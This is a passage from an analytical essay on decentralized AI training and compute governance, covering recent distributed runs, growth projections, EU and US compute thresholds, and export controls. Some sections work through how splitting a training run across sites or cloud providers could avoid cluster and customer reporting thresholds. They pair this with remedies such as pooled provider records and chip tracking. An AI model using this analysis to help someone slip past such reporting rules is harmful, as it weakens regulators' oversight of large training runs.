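The finished models suggest that these losses are tolerable at current model sizes. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 is about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a conventionally trained model from around the same time that used a similar amount of compute. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, against 65.6 percent for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on almost twice as much text. But LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and developers have since learned to choose better training text. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't control for such differences. The comparison shows that a decentralized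 run can produce a sound model, but it doesn't measure how much compute the method wasted.

Epoch AI also estimates how much further training could scale beyond INTELLECT-1, which combined DiLoCo with 8-bit values but used few other methods to reduce communication. Stronger compression could allow a model eight times as large, which would take about 64 times the compute because a larger model also needs proportionally more text. Sending data in the background could double the model's size again and quadruple the compute. Together these steps would raise INTELLECT-1's 6 × 10^22 FLOP to about 1.5 × 10^25, above the European threshold but well short of 10^26. Covenant-72B has confirmed part of the estimate, since it had 7.2 times as many parameters as INTELLECT-1 and spent much less time communicating.

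### The runs so far

The table lists the main decentralized pre-training runs. The compute figures for Consilience and Covenant-72B are calculated with the formula C = 6ND, using 1.2 trillion and 1.1 trillion training tokens respectively. The others are published totals.

| Run | Date | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Who supplied the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | Late 2024 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | Approved contributors, with at most 14 servers of 8 H100s at a time |
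| Consilience 40B (Nous Research) | 2025 | 40 billion | About 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved contributors |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | Reported March 2026 | 72 billion | About 4.8 × 10^23 | Open to anyone with 8 B200s; at least 70 peers in all, 16.9 on average |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis) | May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | 330 outside machines, about 60 at a time, and 44 of Pluralis's own |

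The largest of these runs, Covenant-72B, used about one two-hundredth of 10^26 FLOP. Parameter counts and compute totals are also weak indicators of quality. The Consilience checkpoint that Lidin and colleagues tested took almost five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but scored 24.2 percent on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test on which guessing yields about 25 percent.

Covenant-72B was decentralized because independent owners supplied the chips, but each peer needed at least eight B200s, Nvidia data center chips more powerful than the H100, which ruled out people with gaming computers. On average the run used about 135 B200s at a time. The project accepted no more than 20 contributions per round and paid for them through a blockchain. Fewer peers took part than the team had planned for, so the team had to lengthen the training schedule to reach its target number of tokens.

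The project did make progress on checking work from strangers, a problem that Long considered unsolved in 2024. A program called a validator tests a sample of the submitted updates to see whether each one reduces the model's errors. If an update helps more with other text than with the text assigned to the peer that submitted it, the peer probably copied it, and the validator lowers the peer's score. The team also scaled each accepted update so that no single peer could dominate the average.

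Pluralis set out to use weaker hardware, and barred most data center chips to prove that it could. Brukhman described the result as a run across "thousands" of GPUs, but the technical report lists only 330 outside machines over the 40 days. Pluralis allowed at most 60 outside machines at a time, and its own machines made up about 40 percent of the network. Only Pluralis's machines held the first and last stages of the model.

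The outside machines were more powerful than typical home computers. To join, a machine needed a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of RAM and a download speed of 200 Mbps, which ruled out phones and nearly all laptops. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of RAM. Gaming computers rarely have more than 64, so many of the "consumer GPUs" were probably in professional or rented servers.

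More people wanted to join than Pluralis allowed. Computers at 612 internet addresses automatically sent repeated requests, 3.3 million in all, and Pluralis rejected 99.98 percent of them, mostly because the run was full. Interest from 612 addresses is a good response for an experiment, but it gives little indication of whether hundreds of thousands of people would lend their machines. Pluralis also ran a server that controlled which machines could enter and issued them credentials that expired, so the company could remove a machine by not renewing its credentials.

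### The claim of a 107-billion-parameter model

The blockchain company 0G Labs (2026) objected to the attention that Covenant-72B received. In a press release that March, it claimed to have trained a 107-billion-parameter model eight months earlier, which it called "the largest decentralized AI model on record." It had worked with a subsidiary of the state-owned telephone company China Mobile, and the claim is based on the *DiLoCoX* paper by Qi, Zhu and colleagues.

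The paper describes a short test of a training method. The team removed two of the 80 layers from the design of Qwen1.5, an existing Chinese model, to save memory, and trained the result for 4,000 steps on WikiText-103, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. They used 160 Nvidia A800 GPUs in 20 servers and slowed the connections between them to 1 gigabit per second with software. No independent owners contributed hardware over the internet. In Kryś and colleagues' terms, this was at most a simulation of distributed training.

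The model was also far from fully trained. The system processed 3,728 tokens per second, 357 times faster than the standard method over the same slow links. At that speed it would have needed more than nine years to process the 1.1 trillion tokens used to train Covenant-72B. After 4,000 steps its loss, a measure of prediction error, was 4.20, compared with 3.90 for the standard method. Qi and colleagues call the difference negligible, but it means the model's perplexity was about 35 percent higher. The experiment is useful evidence that a model of this size can run and learn over slow links, but it doesn't make the model the largest that a decentralized network has trained.

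0G Labs also announced that it had begun to retrain the model in public and would release the result. The next day, MPost's *0G Labs Reports 107B Decentralized AI Breakthrough* (2026) described the retraining as in progress. If 0G completes it with a full set of training data and outside hardware, the model would easily exceed Covenant-72B. In late July, Brukhman still gave Covenant-72B as the record.

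Open Athena, a nonprofit that develops AI in public, began training a 535-billion-parameter model in September. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the model uses 23 billion parameters for each token and will be trained on 18 trillion tokens by December 1. The formula gives about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the total for Covenant-72B. The project shares many of the decentralized networks' aims, but its computing power is a gift from the foundation of Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and his wife Lori, rather than a pool contributed by volunteers.

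### When the networks might catch up

Epoch AI put the largest decentralized runs of 2025 about 1,000 times below the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a 2026 blog post, gives nearly the same figure, about 0.1 percent of frontier scale. But the networks had been growing faster. Their largest runs had increased 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20 times a year, while frontier training compute was growing about 5 times a year. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of 20 ÷ 5 = 4 each year, and the time t to close it would follow from

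4^t = 1,000, so t = log 1,000 ÷ log 4 ≈ 5.0 years.

That would bring the networks level with the frontier at the end of 2030. Epoch AI says catching up would take five and a half years, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,000-fold and a date of mid-2031. Reaching the level of 2025's frontier models would take less time, since that target is fixed.

A decentralized network could match frontier training in operations and still produce a less capable model. If a large network needs six times as many operations for the same result, the gap becomes 6,000-fold, and the same calculation gives 6.3 years. The result depends even more on the growth rate. If networks grew tenfold a year, the gap would halve annually, and the original 1,000-fold gap would take ten years to close. If they grew fivefold a year, it would never close.

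Recent growth looks more like the last case. Between INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 and the report on Covenant-72B in March 2026, the largest compute total in the table rose about eightfold, or roughly fivefold a year. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, and one large project could change the rate. But there is good reason to expect the early pace to slow, because the first experiments were so small that a team could multiply their compute many times by adding a few servers. Another twentyfold increase from Covenant-72B would require thousands of B200s.

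*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that no one knows how well low-communication training can keep up with the frontier, but warns that large training runs could become much harder to detect within a decade if the methods continue to scale. Epoch AI's original projection is consistent with that warning, but growth has been slower since 2024 and would have to speed up again for this to happen.

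### How large a network could become

There are enough chips for decentralized training of frontier models. Epoch AI counts AI chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon with the combined computing power of about 15.7 million H100s. The largest data centers hold the equivalent of about 300,000, less than 2 percent of the total. Many of the other chips may sit idle for long periods, but their owners bought them for other work, and a training network would obtain only a fraction of them. To estimate that fraction, Epoch AI looked at two networks that attracted hardware from many owners.

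According to Epoch AI, Folding@home peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, about twice the figure Long used. A training network with that speed would perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. That is comparable to the compute used to train GPT-4 or Llama 3, but less than was used for the frontier models of 2025.

Bitcoin suggests a much higher upper limit. According to a mining company's accounts, equipment and buildings cost $30 million per unit of mining capacity, and the network had about 943 units. Epoch AI therefore values the network at roughly $30 billion, enough to build a one-gigawatt AI data center that could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. But mining machines can't train models, so someone would have to spend the $30 billion again on AI chips. Bitcoin miners also know they can sell what they earn, whereas contributors to a training network would be betting on income from a model that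 doesn't exist yet.

Epoch AI infers from these examples that today's networks could become 30 to 3,000 times as fast and, with longer runs, train models with 50 to 5,000 times as much compute. The speed range implies that today's networks run at about 10^17 FLOP/s. Yet the same article puts the largest active network, which trained Covenant-72B, at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, only 300 times slower than a frontier data center.

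The lower figure seems right. In each round, a Covenant peer processed 30 batches of 192 text sequences, each 2,048 tokens long, or about 11.8 million tokens. By the formula, this took 5.1 × 10^18 FLOP. A round lasted about 21 minutes, so one peer delivered roughly 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and the average of 16.9 peers delivered about 7 × 10^16. Epoch AI's frontier data center, at 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s, was more than 4,000 times as fast. To reach 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, the network would have needed about 2,900 peers with 23,000 B200s in total, and more if the additional copies of the model made training less efficient.

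Epoch AI also expects the rapid growth to last three to six years before it reaches these ceilings. At 20 times a year, however, a 50-fold increase takes 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8. The three-to-six-year estimate makes sense only if the ceilings also rise about fivefold a year, along with the frontier. If the ceilings stay fixed, even a network as large as Bitcoin would fall short of the frontier, because frontier training compute would have grown almost a hundredfold by the time the network reached that size.

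### Phones and laptops

Brukhman imagined a network that also included millions of laptops and phones. *AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes the United States and China delaying the creation of superintelligence until 2040. The group offers the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction, and calls the policy Plan A. Plan A limits AI training by international agreement and depends on knowing where AI chips are. Consumer devices would be a way around it, so the group needed an estimate of what they could do.

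Astral Codex Ten reports the plan's estimate that one frontier training run would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world. People use several billion of these devices, so the run would need hundreds of millions, while Folding@home peaked at a little over 2 million. The post argues that only a government like China's could conceivably organize this, and that it couldn't do so secretly.

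The percentage is based on current devices and the current frontier. If frontier runs grew fivefold in a year and consumer devices hardly improved, the share would rise to between 25 and 50 percent. Plan A treats the opposite case as more worrying. Under the plan, governments would hold back the growth of frontier training, while an economic boom might greatly increase the production of consumer hardware. Someone could then acquire enough of it without attracting attention. At current growth rates, consumer hardware would not double from its present level until the mid-2030s.

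### What could change the answer

A network might grow much faster if owners of large data centers joined it, but a government could then find it easily. Developments that would make small machines more useful matter more to the futility argument.

*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) tested one such idea. In ordinary training, the early layers of a model can't improve until correction signals have come back through all the later ones. Toth and Oprisa gave each block of layers its own training target, so a machine could train one block without holding or waiting for the rest. On a small text dataset, their model, trained on a single GPU, reached a loss of 1.36, compared with about 1.32 for the same kind of model trained in the usual way.

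In a simulated network, the method worked almost as well when 86 percent of the updates arrived on time as when all of them did, but clearly worse when only 22 percent did. Toth and Oprisa also connected machines over the public internet, where the model improved, but by less. Nobody has shown that the method works for models thousands of times larger. If it did, the memory of a home computer would no longer be an obstacle, but the network would still need to perform the same enormous number of operations.

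Reinforcement learning is a more immediate challenge to the argument from scale, because much of the work is generating attempts at a problem. A program scores these attempts, and the training step makes the better ones more likely. Machines that only generate attempts don't have to exchange gradients. They download the current parameters, work alone and send back text, which takes very little bandwidth. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, they can use parameters two to five steps out of date, so a slow connection delays them less.

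Prime Intellect used this method for INTELLECT-2, which Epoch AI describes as the largest decentralized reinforcement learning run to date. More than 800 machines generated attempts used to improve QwQ-32B, an existing open model with 32 billion parameters. The team discarded any group of attempts that all did equally well or badly, because such a group doesn't show what to change in the model. This required more attempts, and the machines that generated them supplied four times as much compute as those that updated the model, so about 80 percent of the work suited a scattered network.

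Slow connections still matter somewhat. At 16 bits per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 gigabytes, and each new version would take more than two hours to download at 60 Mbps. Each machine, or small group of machines, also has to hold the whole model to run it.

How far this can go depends mainly on the supply of capable open models. If companies keep publishing models close to the frontier, a network could improve one of them without doing a huge pre-training run, and the gap between its pre-training compute and the frontier's would matter much less. That would make Labenz's version of the first premise plausible even if networks still could not do what Brukhman's version requires. Astral Codex Ten doubts that the supply will last, since recent open models cost more than $100 million to train and companies may not give away models that cost $10 billion.

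It is also unclear whether decentralized networks will do this work. Prime Intellect, which was founded to train models across the internet, used a single centralized cluster for INTELLECT-3, a larger project that again used asynchronous reinforcement learning. Even so, Epoch AI thinks the project's success prepares the way for larger decentralized runs.

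## What compute thresholds count and what a divided training run would escape

The second premise of the futility argument is that compute rules would miss training on scattered machines. The legal definition might not cover a training run that a developer divides among several places, or it might cover the run but officials might never learn of it. Lawmakers can correct a faulty definition with one sentence, but finding an unreported run requires someone to collect records.

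Dividing a training run affects each of the three kinds of compute threshold differently. A model threshold applies to the total computation used to train one model. A cluster threshold applies to the speed of a group of connected chips, whatever their owner does with them. A customer threshold applies to the computing that a cloud provider supplies to one customer.

### Model thresholds

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as having "high-impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that the total includes all work "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pre-training, producing synthetic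 training data, and fine-tuning (further training on narrower material). The total does not depend on where or when the work is done, so a developer who pre-trains a model in one data center and refines it months later in another must add the two amounts.

California's 2025 law SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, developers who exceed it must publish safety information and report incidents, may not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and face penalties of up to $1 million. Some of the duties also depend on company size.

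President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the same number until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The order (Federal Register, 2023) applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer could not have avoided the threshold by switching to whole-number arithmetic. Companies had to tell the government about their training plans, the security of their models' parameters and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

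In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a regulation to carry out the order. It would have applied to any training run of more than 10^26 operations (Federal Register, 2024). BIS specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, which is the convention behind the formula C = 6ND. Without that note, a developer might have counted the pair as one operation and reported half the total.

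The BIS text is less clear than the European one about training in stages. It defined training broadly enough to include fine-tuning, but it set the limit for a "training run" and did not specify whether to add together the compute from successive runs on the same model. Under any ordinary reading, though, several sites training one model at the same time are doing a single run.

Some developers start from a model that someone else trained. Under SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model. A decentralized network that improved an existing model with less compute would not have created one.

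Someone must also carry out the duties that a model threshold triggers. In distributed training, that is clearly the company that coordinates everything. For decentralized training, BIS's reporting duty applied broadly. It fell on any American person or organization, and on anyone located in the United States, who conducted a large enough run, and BIS's definition of a company could include "any group of persons who are organized in some manner." BIS did not say whether somebody who lends a few chips to a network is conducting the run. This would hardly matter for the networks built so far, since each had an organizer, such as Prime Intellect or Pluralis, that officials could hold responsible. But a network without an owner, which is the kind Long wants, might produce a model that the law covers without anyone clearly having to report it.

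### Cluster thresholds

Executive Order 14110 also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power, even if the cluster never trained a model. Until the Commerce Department set other conditions, this applied to machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter", with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10^20 operations per second.

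The words "single datacenter" left an obvious gap. A company with two data centers, each capable of 6 × 10^19 operations per second, would not have had to report either, even if they were next to each other and were used to train the same model.

BIS left those words out of its September 2024 proposal. The new definition covered machines "transitively connected by data center networking" of more than 300 gigabits per second. "Transitively" means that if machine A is linked to B, and B to C, all three belong to the same cluster. A company that joined its sites with fast enough fiber might have had to report them as one cluster, although BIS did not say whether a cable between cities counts as data center networking. Sites that use a low-communication method like DiLoCo can train together over much slower connections, and the proposal would have treated them as separate clusters.

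### Customer thresholds

The executive order also told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers, which rent chips to developers, to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Until Commerce chose its own criteria, a model counted only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster that met the single-datacenter definition. This is the clearest case of a rule that a divided run would escape as a matter of law, because the test for a model included the location of the chips.

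In January 2024, Commerce proposed two separate duties for cloud providers. According to the law firm Baker Botts, providers would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to disclose when foreign persons trained large models that could be used for cyberattacks. A summary on JD Supra, a legal news site, says the second duty applied when a provider had "knowledge" of such training. Commerce did not set a threshold number of operations. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* reports that the department planned to set the technical conditions later, and asked the public which red flags should lead a provider to presume that a customer was training such a model.

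The month before, Lennart Heim and Janet Egan had recommended a true customer threshold in a comment to BIS, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (2023). They proposed that providers check the identity of any customer who uses more than 10^26 operations, a practice that banks call "know your customer", or KYC. Providers could calculate the total from their bills, without looking at the customer's code or data. They would receive warnings when a customer reached 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and would cut off any customer who reached 100 percent without having passed the check.

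### One run at four sites

Heim and Egan calculate that 10^26 operations in 60 days would take at least 48,000 H100s working at 40 percent of capacity. Suppose a developer puts 12,000 at each of four sites and uses slightly more than 10^26 operations in total. The chips' combined theoretical speed is

10^26 ÷ (60 × 86,400 seconds × 0.4) ≈ 4.8 × 10^19 operations per second,

or 1.2 × 10^19 at each site. The table shows whether each rule covers this run, first if the developer owns the sites and then if it rents each one from a different cloud provider. It assumes that the developer falls under the law in question and, for the rules on foreign customers, that it is foreign. The European and Californian rules are in force.

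| Rule | What it counts | Developer owns all four sites | Developer rents from four providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Model, 10^25 FLOP | Covered | Covered |
| California SB 53 | Model, 10^26 FLOP | Covered | Covered |
| Executive Order 14110 and the September 2024 BIS proposal | Model, 10^26 operations | Covered | Covered |
| Executive Order 14110 | Cluster in one data center | Not covered | Not covered |
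| September 2024 BIS proposal | Cluster with fast connections | Not covered | Not covered |
| Executive Order 14110, interim test for foreign customers | Model and cluster together | Does not apply | Not covered |
| January 2024 proposal for cloud providers | Foreign customers' identity; criteria for training reports left open | Does not apply | Identity checks apply; a training report is uncertain |
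| Heim and Egan's recommendation | Customer, 10^26 operations | Does not apply | Not covered unless providers combine their records |

The model thresholds cover the run in every case. Each site alone performs about 2.5 × 10^25 operations, which exceeds the European threshold for a whole model.

The run falls below the cluster thresholds, and it would do so even if all 48,000 chips were in a single building instead of divided into four groups. Together they perform less than half the limit of 10^20 operations per second. H100s are about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which would bring the total just short of the limit. A cluster exactly at the limit, working at 40 percent of capacity, would finish 10^26 operations in about 29 days. A developer willing to wait longer can use a smaller cluster.

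Dividing the run matters to a developer that wants to finish sooner. To finish in 20 days, it would need three times as many chips, with a combined speed of about 1.4 × 10^20 operations per second. Under the executive order, it would have had to report the chips if they were all in one data center, but not if they were split equally among four sites. BIS's revised definition would have covered the four sites only if the connections between them were fast enough.

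Much larger runs would exceed the limit at each site even if they were divided. The chips in Epoch AI's hypothetical 23-site run have a combined speed of 2 × 10^22 operations per second, or almost 9 × 10^20 per site, which is nearly nine times the limit. The company would have had to report every one of its data centers, even though it had divided the run among more sites than anyone is known to have used. A cluster threshold with a single-datacenter condition is therefore weakest for mid-sized runs, which need one or a few times the limit.

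Dividing a training run among sites helps a developer avoid a customer threshold only if the sites belong to different providers. If one company rented out all four sites, it would add up the customer's bills and find more than 10^26 operations. With four providers, each would see about a quarter of the threshold, below even the first of Heim and Egan's warnings. A developer that owns its chips isn't anyone's customer, so it could train the whole model in one building without coming under the rule. A customer threshold can therefore only supplement a rule for developers.

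### What officials could find out

A developer who exceeds a model threshold at four sites has the same duties as one who does so at a single site, but officials would mostly have to rely on the developer to tell them. The reporting system in the 2024 BIS proposal would have given the government a good overview of companies that cooperated. Companies would have emailed each quarter about the runs and clusters they planned for the next six months, and answered follow-up questions within 30 days. After reporting once, a company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this each quarter for seven more quarters.

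*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* warns that a threshold is ineffective if regulators cannot tell whether a developer has reached it. Some scholars have therefore proposed that developers report the compute they use and cloud providers report the compute they supply, so that officials could compare the two. A register of clusters could serve a similar purpose. If a company registered an enormous data center but reported no models, officials would have good reason to ask what it was doing there. They would lose that reason if the company divided the chips among sites too small to require registration, but the company would still have a legal duty to report the model.

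The European Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of models above the threshold. A provider that understated its training compute could therefore still face the same duties. But designation would usually come only after people outside the company could use the model, which is late if the purpose is to have it tested and secured during development.

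### Ball's objection and compute structuring

Dean Ball's main example of the trouble divided training would cause was a customer threshold. To spare small customers identity checks, lawmakers exempt anyone who uses less than a certain amount of compute. Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that publishing that amount gives people who want to avoid the checks "precise instructions" for doing so, because they only have to keep their use of each facility below it. He also asks how a cloud provider is supposed to know the "potential capabilities" of a model that nobody has trained yet.

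The objection works well against SB 1047, which would have required identity checks only for customers who used enough compute to train a covered model. It works less well against the January 2024 proposal, which Ball expected to become another example, because its identity checks would have applied to foreign customers generally. Only the reports on training depended on a model's size or capabilities. A foreign developer who divided its work among four providers would have had to identify itself to all four, though perhaps none would have known enough to file a report.

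Ball also assumes that the limit would apply to each facility separately. If a provider added up each customer's use across all its data centers, a developer would gain no advantage from using several of them and would have to involve other companies to escape the limit.

Kryś and colleagues call dividing a run among cloud providers "compute structuring." The term comes from money laundering law, where structuring means splitting a large transaction into smaller ones so that none reaches the amount a bank must report. Kryś and colleagues conclude that low-communication training makes structuring significantly more feasible, although they are uncertain how likely anyone is to attempt it. They also think work on customer checks and monitoring is advancing too slowly to keep up.

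Heim and Egan apply the idea of structuring to training compute thresholds in general, but the comparison with banking fits customer thresholds better than model thresholds. Someone who splits $30,000 into four deposits has made four transactions, each below the $10,000 limit they cite, and a developer can use structuring to stay below a customer threshold in a similar way. But a training run split into four parts still produces one model with the same total compute, so structuring only makes a violation of a model threshold harder to discover.

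Heim and Egan anticipated the problem in 2023 and looked to banks for remedies. They recommended that providers share information about customers who come close to the threshold. Private set intersection, a technique that lets companies find the customers they have in common without revealing their full lists, would help protect privacy and might ease concerns under competition law. Providers would also ask who ultimately owns each customer, making it harder for one developer to pose as several companies. Twice a year, they would tell the government how much computing they had supplied to each region. A sudden increase in small orders from one country might indicate structuring, although it would not identify the customer.

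These remedies depend on how close to the threshold a customer must come before providers share information about it. In the four-site example, each provider supplies about 25 percent of the threshold, so all four would share information if the limit were 20 percent, but none would if it were 50 percent. The lower limit would not be very burdensome. Heim and Egan estimate that renting enough chips for 10^26 operations would have cost at least $350 million in 2023, so a customer at 20 percent would still have spent about $70 million. A harder problem is that providers in other countries may not take part. Heim and Egan acknowledge that developers might move to places with fewer rules, and they wanted the United States to agree on a common system with its allies.

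### How many owners there are to watch

Heim and Pilz point out that only around a dozen companies own enough computing power for a frontier model, which is also a reply to the worry about structuring. According to Transformer, a government could track those companies' chip purchases without finding every building where they install the chips. Cloud providers know which customers rent a lot of computing power across their facilities, and a program for sharing information among providers could reveal a customer who had split a run between them.

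Other estimates are similar, although they count slightly different things. In 2023, Heim and Egan wrote that fewer than a dozen developers trained models at the scale of 10^26 operations. In its 2024 proposal, BIS expected the reporting thresholds to cover zero to 15 companies. Heim and Egan also cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, enough for a large training run, and add that leading American technology companies owned most of them. Only a minority of these data centers contained AI chips.

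The reply answers the futility argument well for distributed training. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to keep their lead because they can adopt any useful method that the decentralized projects invent. Transformer adds that such training would be hard to hide because the sites would need large, conspicuous fiber connections. That point is weaker now that Covenant AI has trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. But the number of companies that own enough chips does not depend on how the chips are connected.

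The weakness of this argument is that Heim and Pilz were talking about frontier models, while the thresholds are fixed numbers. The 48,000 H100s in the four-site example are only about 0.3 percent of the AI computing power that Epoch AI counts worldwide. More than a dozen organizations could probably buy or rent that many by now, and Ball's point about cheaper compute suggests that the number will grow. A tenth as many chips would reach the European threshold.

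In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, estimates that dispersed hardware could in principle exceed current thresholds. The estimated cost rises from about $31 million at 10^25 FLOP to $3.8 billion at 10^26, though the model extrapolates far beyond any scale that researchers have tested. Very few organizations could spend billions on chips without attracting attention, so the reply from Heim and Pilz still holds fairly well for a threshold of 10^26. Many more could spend $31 million unnoticed, so for the European threshold of 10^25 a government would need another way to learn about their purchases, such as the chip tracking that Rahman recommends.

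Reinforcement learning might also weaken the reply. Transformer notes that companies might rely less on large facilities and conspicuous cables because this kind of training needs less communication. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, cautioned that it was less well understood. It would still require many chips, and if a dozen companies owned them, the government could still watch those companies.

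Decentralized networks have no such short list of owners, but for now their training runs are too small to reach the general thresholds. Even Covenant-72B used only about a twentieth of the compute at which the European threshold is set. Unlike the frontier, though, the thresholds are fixed, so the networks could grow to reach them. If their largest runs kept growing about fivefold a year, as they have recently, they would very roughly reach 10^25 FLOP in early 2028 and 10^26 in mid-2029.

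Decentralized networks have already exceeded the 10^23 operations that Executive Order 14110 set as the threshold for biological models, but the models they trained used general text. A threshold that low was hard to enforce even for training in one place, because reaching it would take only about a thousandth of the chips needed for 10^26 operations, few enough to fit in an ordinary server room. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that officials might also struggle to verify how much of a model's training data was biological.

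## Whether export controls lose their force when chips need not be in one place

Export controls restrict the sale of chips, so a developer cannot escape them by dividing a training run among several sites. Decentralized training would defeat the controls only if it gave a restricted country computing power it could not otherwise use.

A supporter of the futility argument might expect a country to get around export controls by pooling the chips it already has, including old ones from before the controls, slower ones from its own factories, and those in small data centers too far apart to work together in the ordinary way. Its companies could also use chips abroad over the internet, so that no restricted hardware crosses the border. Dean Ball listed Chinese developers among those who would gain from better decentralized training methods, and Brukhman claimed that nobody could sanction a worldwide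 network.

Pooling chips at home lets chips in different locations work on the same model, but it doesn't increase the number of chips. A country can add to its supply by using chips abroad, but this requires no new training method, since a company can rent space in one large foreign data center and train there in the ordinary way.

### What Chinese developers have done

China is the main target of US chip controls. 0G Labs and a subsidiary of China Mobile ran their short DiLoCoX test on 160 A800s, which Nvidia adapted from an older chip for the Chinese market after the first US controls. Together they were only about as fast as 50 H100s. The test did not link distant data centers or combine Nvidia and Chinese chips, so it is weak evidence that China could pool its hardware.

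Mixing chips is difficult because the faster ones normally have to wait for the slower ones at every exchange. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo removes much of the waiting. Google has published the method, so Chinese companies can use it too, but Google has reported only fairly small runs.

Reports about leading Chinese models suggest that their developers took the simpler course of seeking the best chips they could reach, instead of making do with older ones spread over many sites. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told the Hindustan Times that, according to the White House, the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model in Thailand on servers with Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. The newsletter ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese companies. Those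 companies could only have rented or smuggled such chips. This evidence consists of a rival government's accusation and an outsider's inference, and none of it comes from the companies.

### What a fixed stock of chips can do

The main reply to the futility argument is that spreading a run over many sites creates no chips and wastes some of their output. Suppose a country has 100,000 H100-equivalents, each a quantity of computing power equal to one H100. Working at 40 percent of capacity for 100 days in one place, they perform

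100,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

If a country divides 100,000 chips among distant sites and loses 20 percent of their output, the total falls to about 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP. To make up the difference, it would have to train for 125 days instead of 100 or find another 25,000 chips. If export controls had kept half the chips out, the remaining 50,000 would perform 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP in one place or 1.4 × 10^26 if scattered, and no way of arranging them would make up for the missing 50,000.

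The example assumes that the country could already use all its chips together, which is often untrue. ChinaTalk counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips toward China's compute for frontier training. It estimates that the chips Chinese companies rent abroad equal about 1.2 million H100s. That is a third of the compute China can use for frontier training but only a fifth of all its AI compute, which implies totals of about 3.6 million and 6 million H100-equivalents. The difference, 2.4 million, is compute that China has but cannot currently use for its largest runs. If most of it is excluded only because its clusters are too small, low-communication training could make it usable.

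How much this would add depends on how much compute is lost as more clusters train together. Grouping 2.4 million H100-equivalents into clusters of 2,000 would make 1,200 clusters, and Epoch AI's rough trend implies that this many would lose three-quarters of their compute. They would then contribute the same as 600,000 H100s in one place, or half of what China rents abroad. They would also have to stop whatever they do now, such as running models for users. ChinaTalk calls its figures illustrative, and Epoch AI's trend comes from much smaller experiments, so the true gain could be quite different. Pooling can weaken an export control by making better use of chips a country already has, but a country that has pooled all its chips needs more of them to go further.

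Kryś and colleagues conclude that export controls will remain relevant for the foreseeable future. They argue that low-communication training changes how developers can use compute but doesn't reduce how much they need, so whoever has the most chips keeps an advantage. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (2026) describes how American companies, including Google, Cisco and Marvell, are developing networks to combine distant sites because single data centers run short of power, cooling and space. Training across sites may therefore help a country with many chips as much as a country with few.

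Kryś and colleagues also note that very fast memory often accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips. They suggest that export controls might focus more on memory and on the equipment that connects chips within a server. This would be a suitable way to restrict low-communication training, which reduces traffic between sites but still needs chips that work closely together at each one.

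Gretzinger's *The Chip, Not the Code* defends the controls with the stronger claim that a frontier training run has to happen in one place, and that over ordinary internet connections it "effectively does not run at all." But GPT-4.5 was trained in more than one place, and Covenant-72B, though smaller than a frontier model, was trained over ordinary internet connections. The essay's other argument, that the supply chain for chips is concentrated, is better because it holds however fast the connections between chips become.

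### The rule on rented compute

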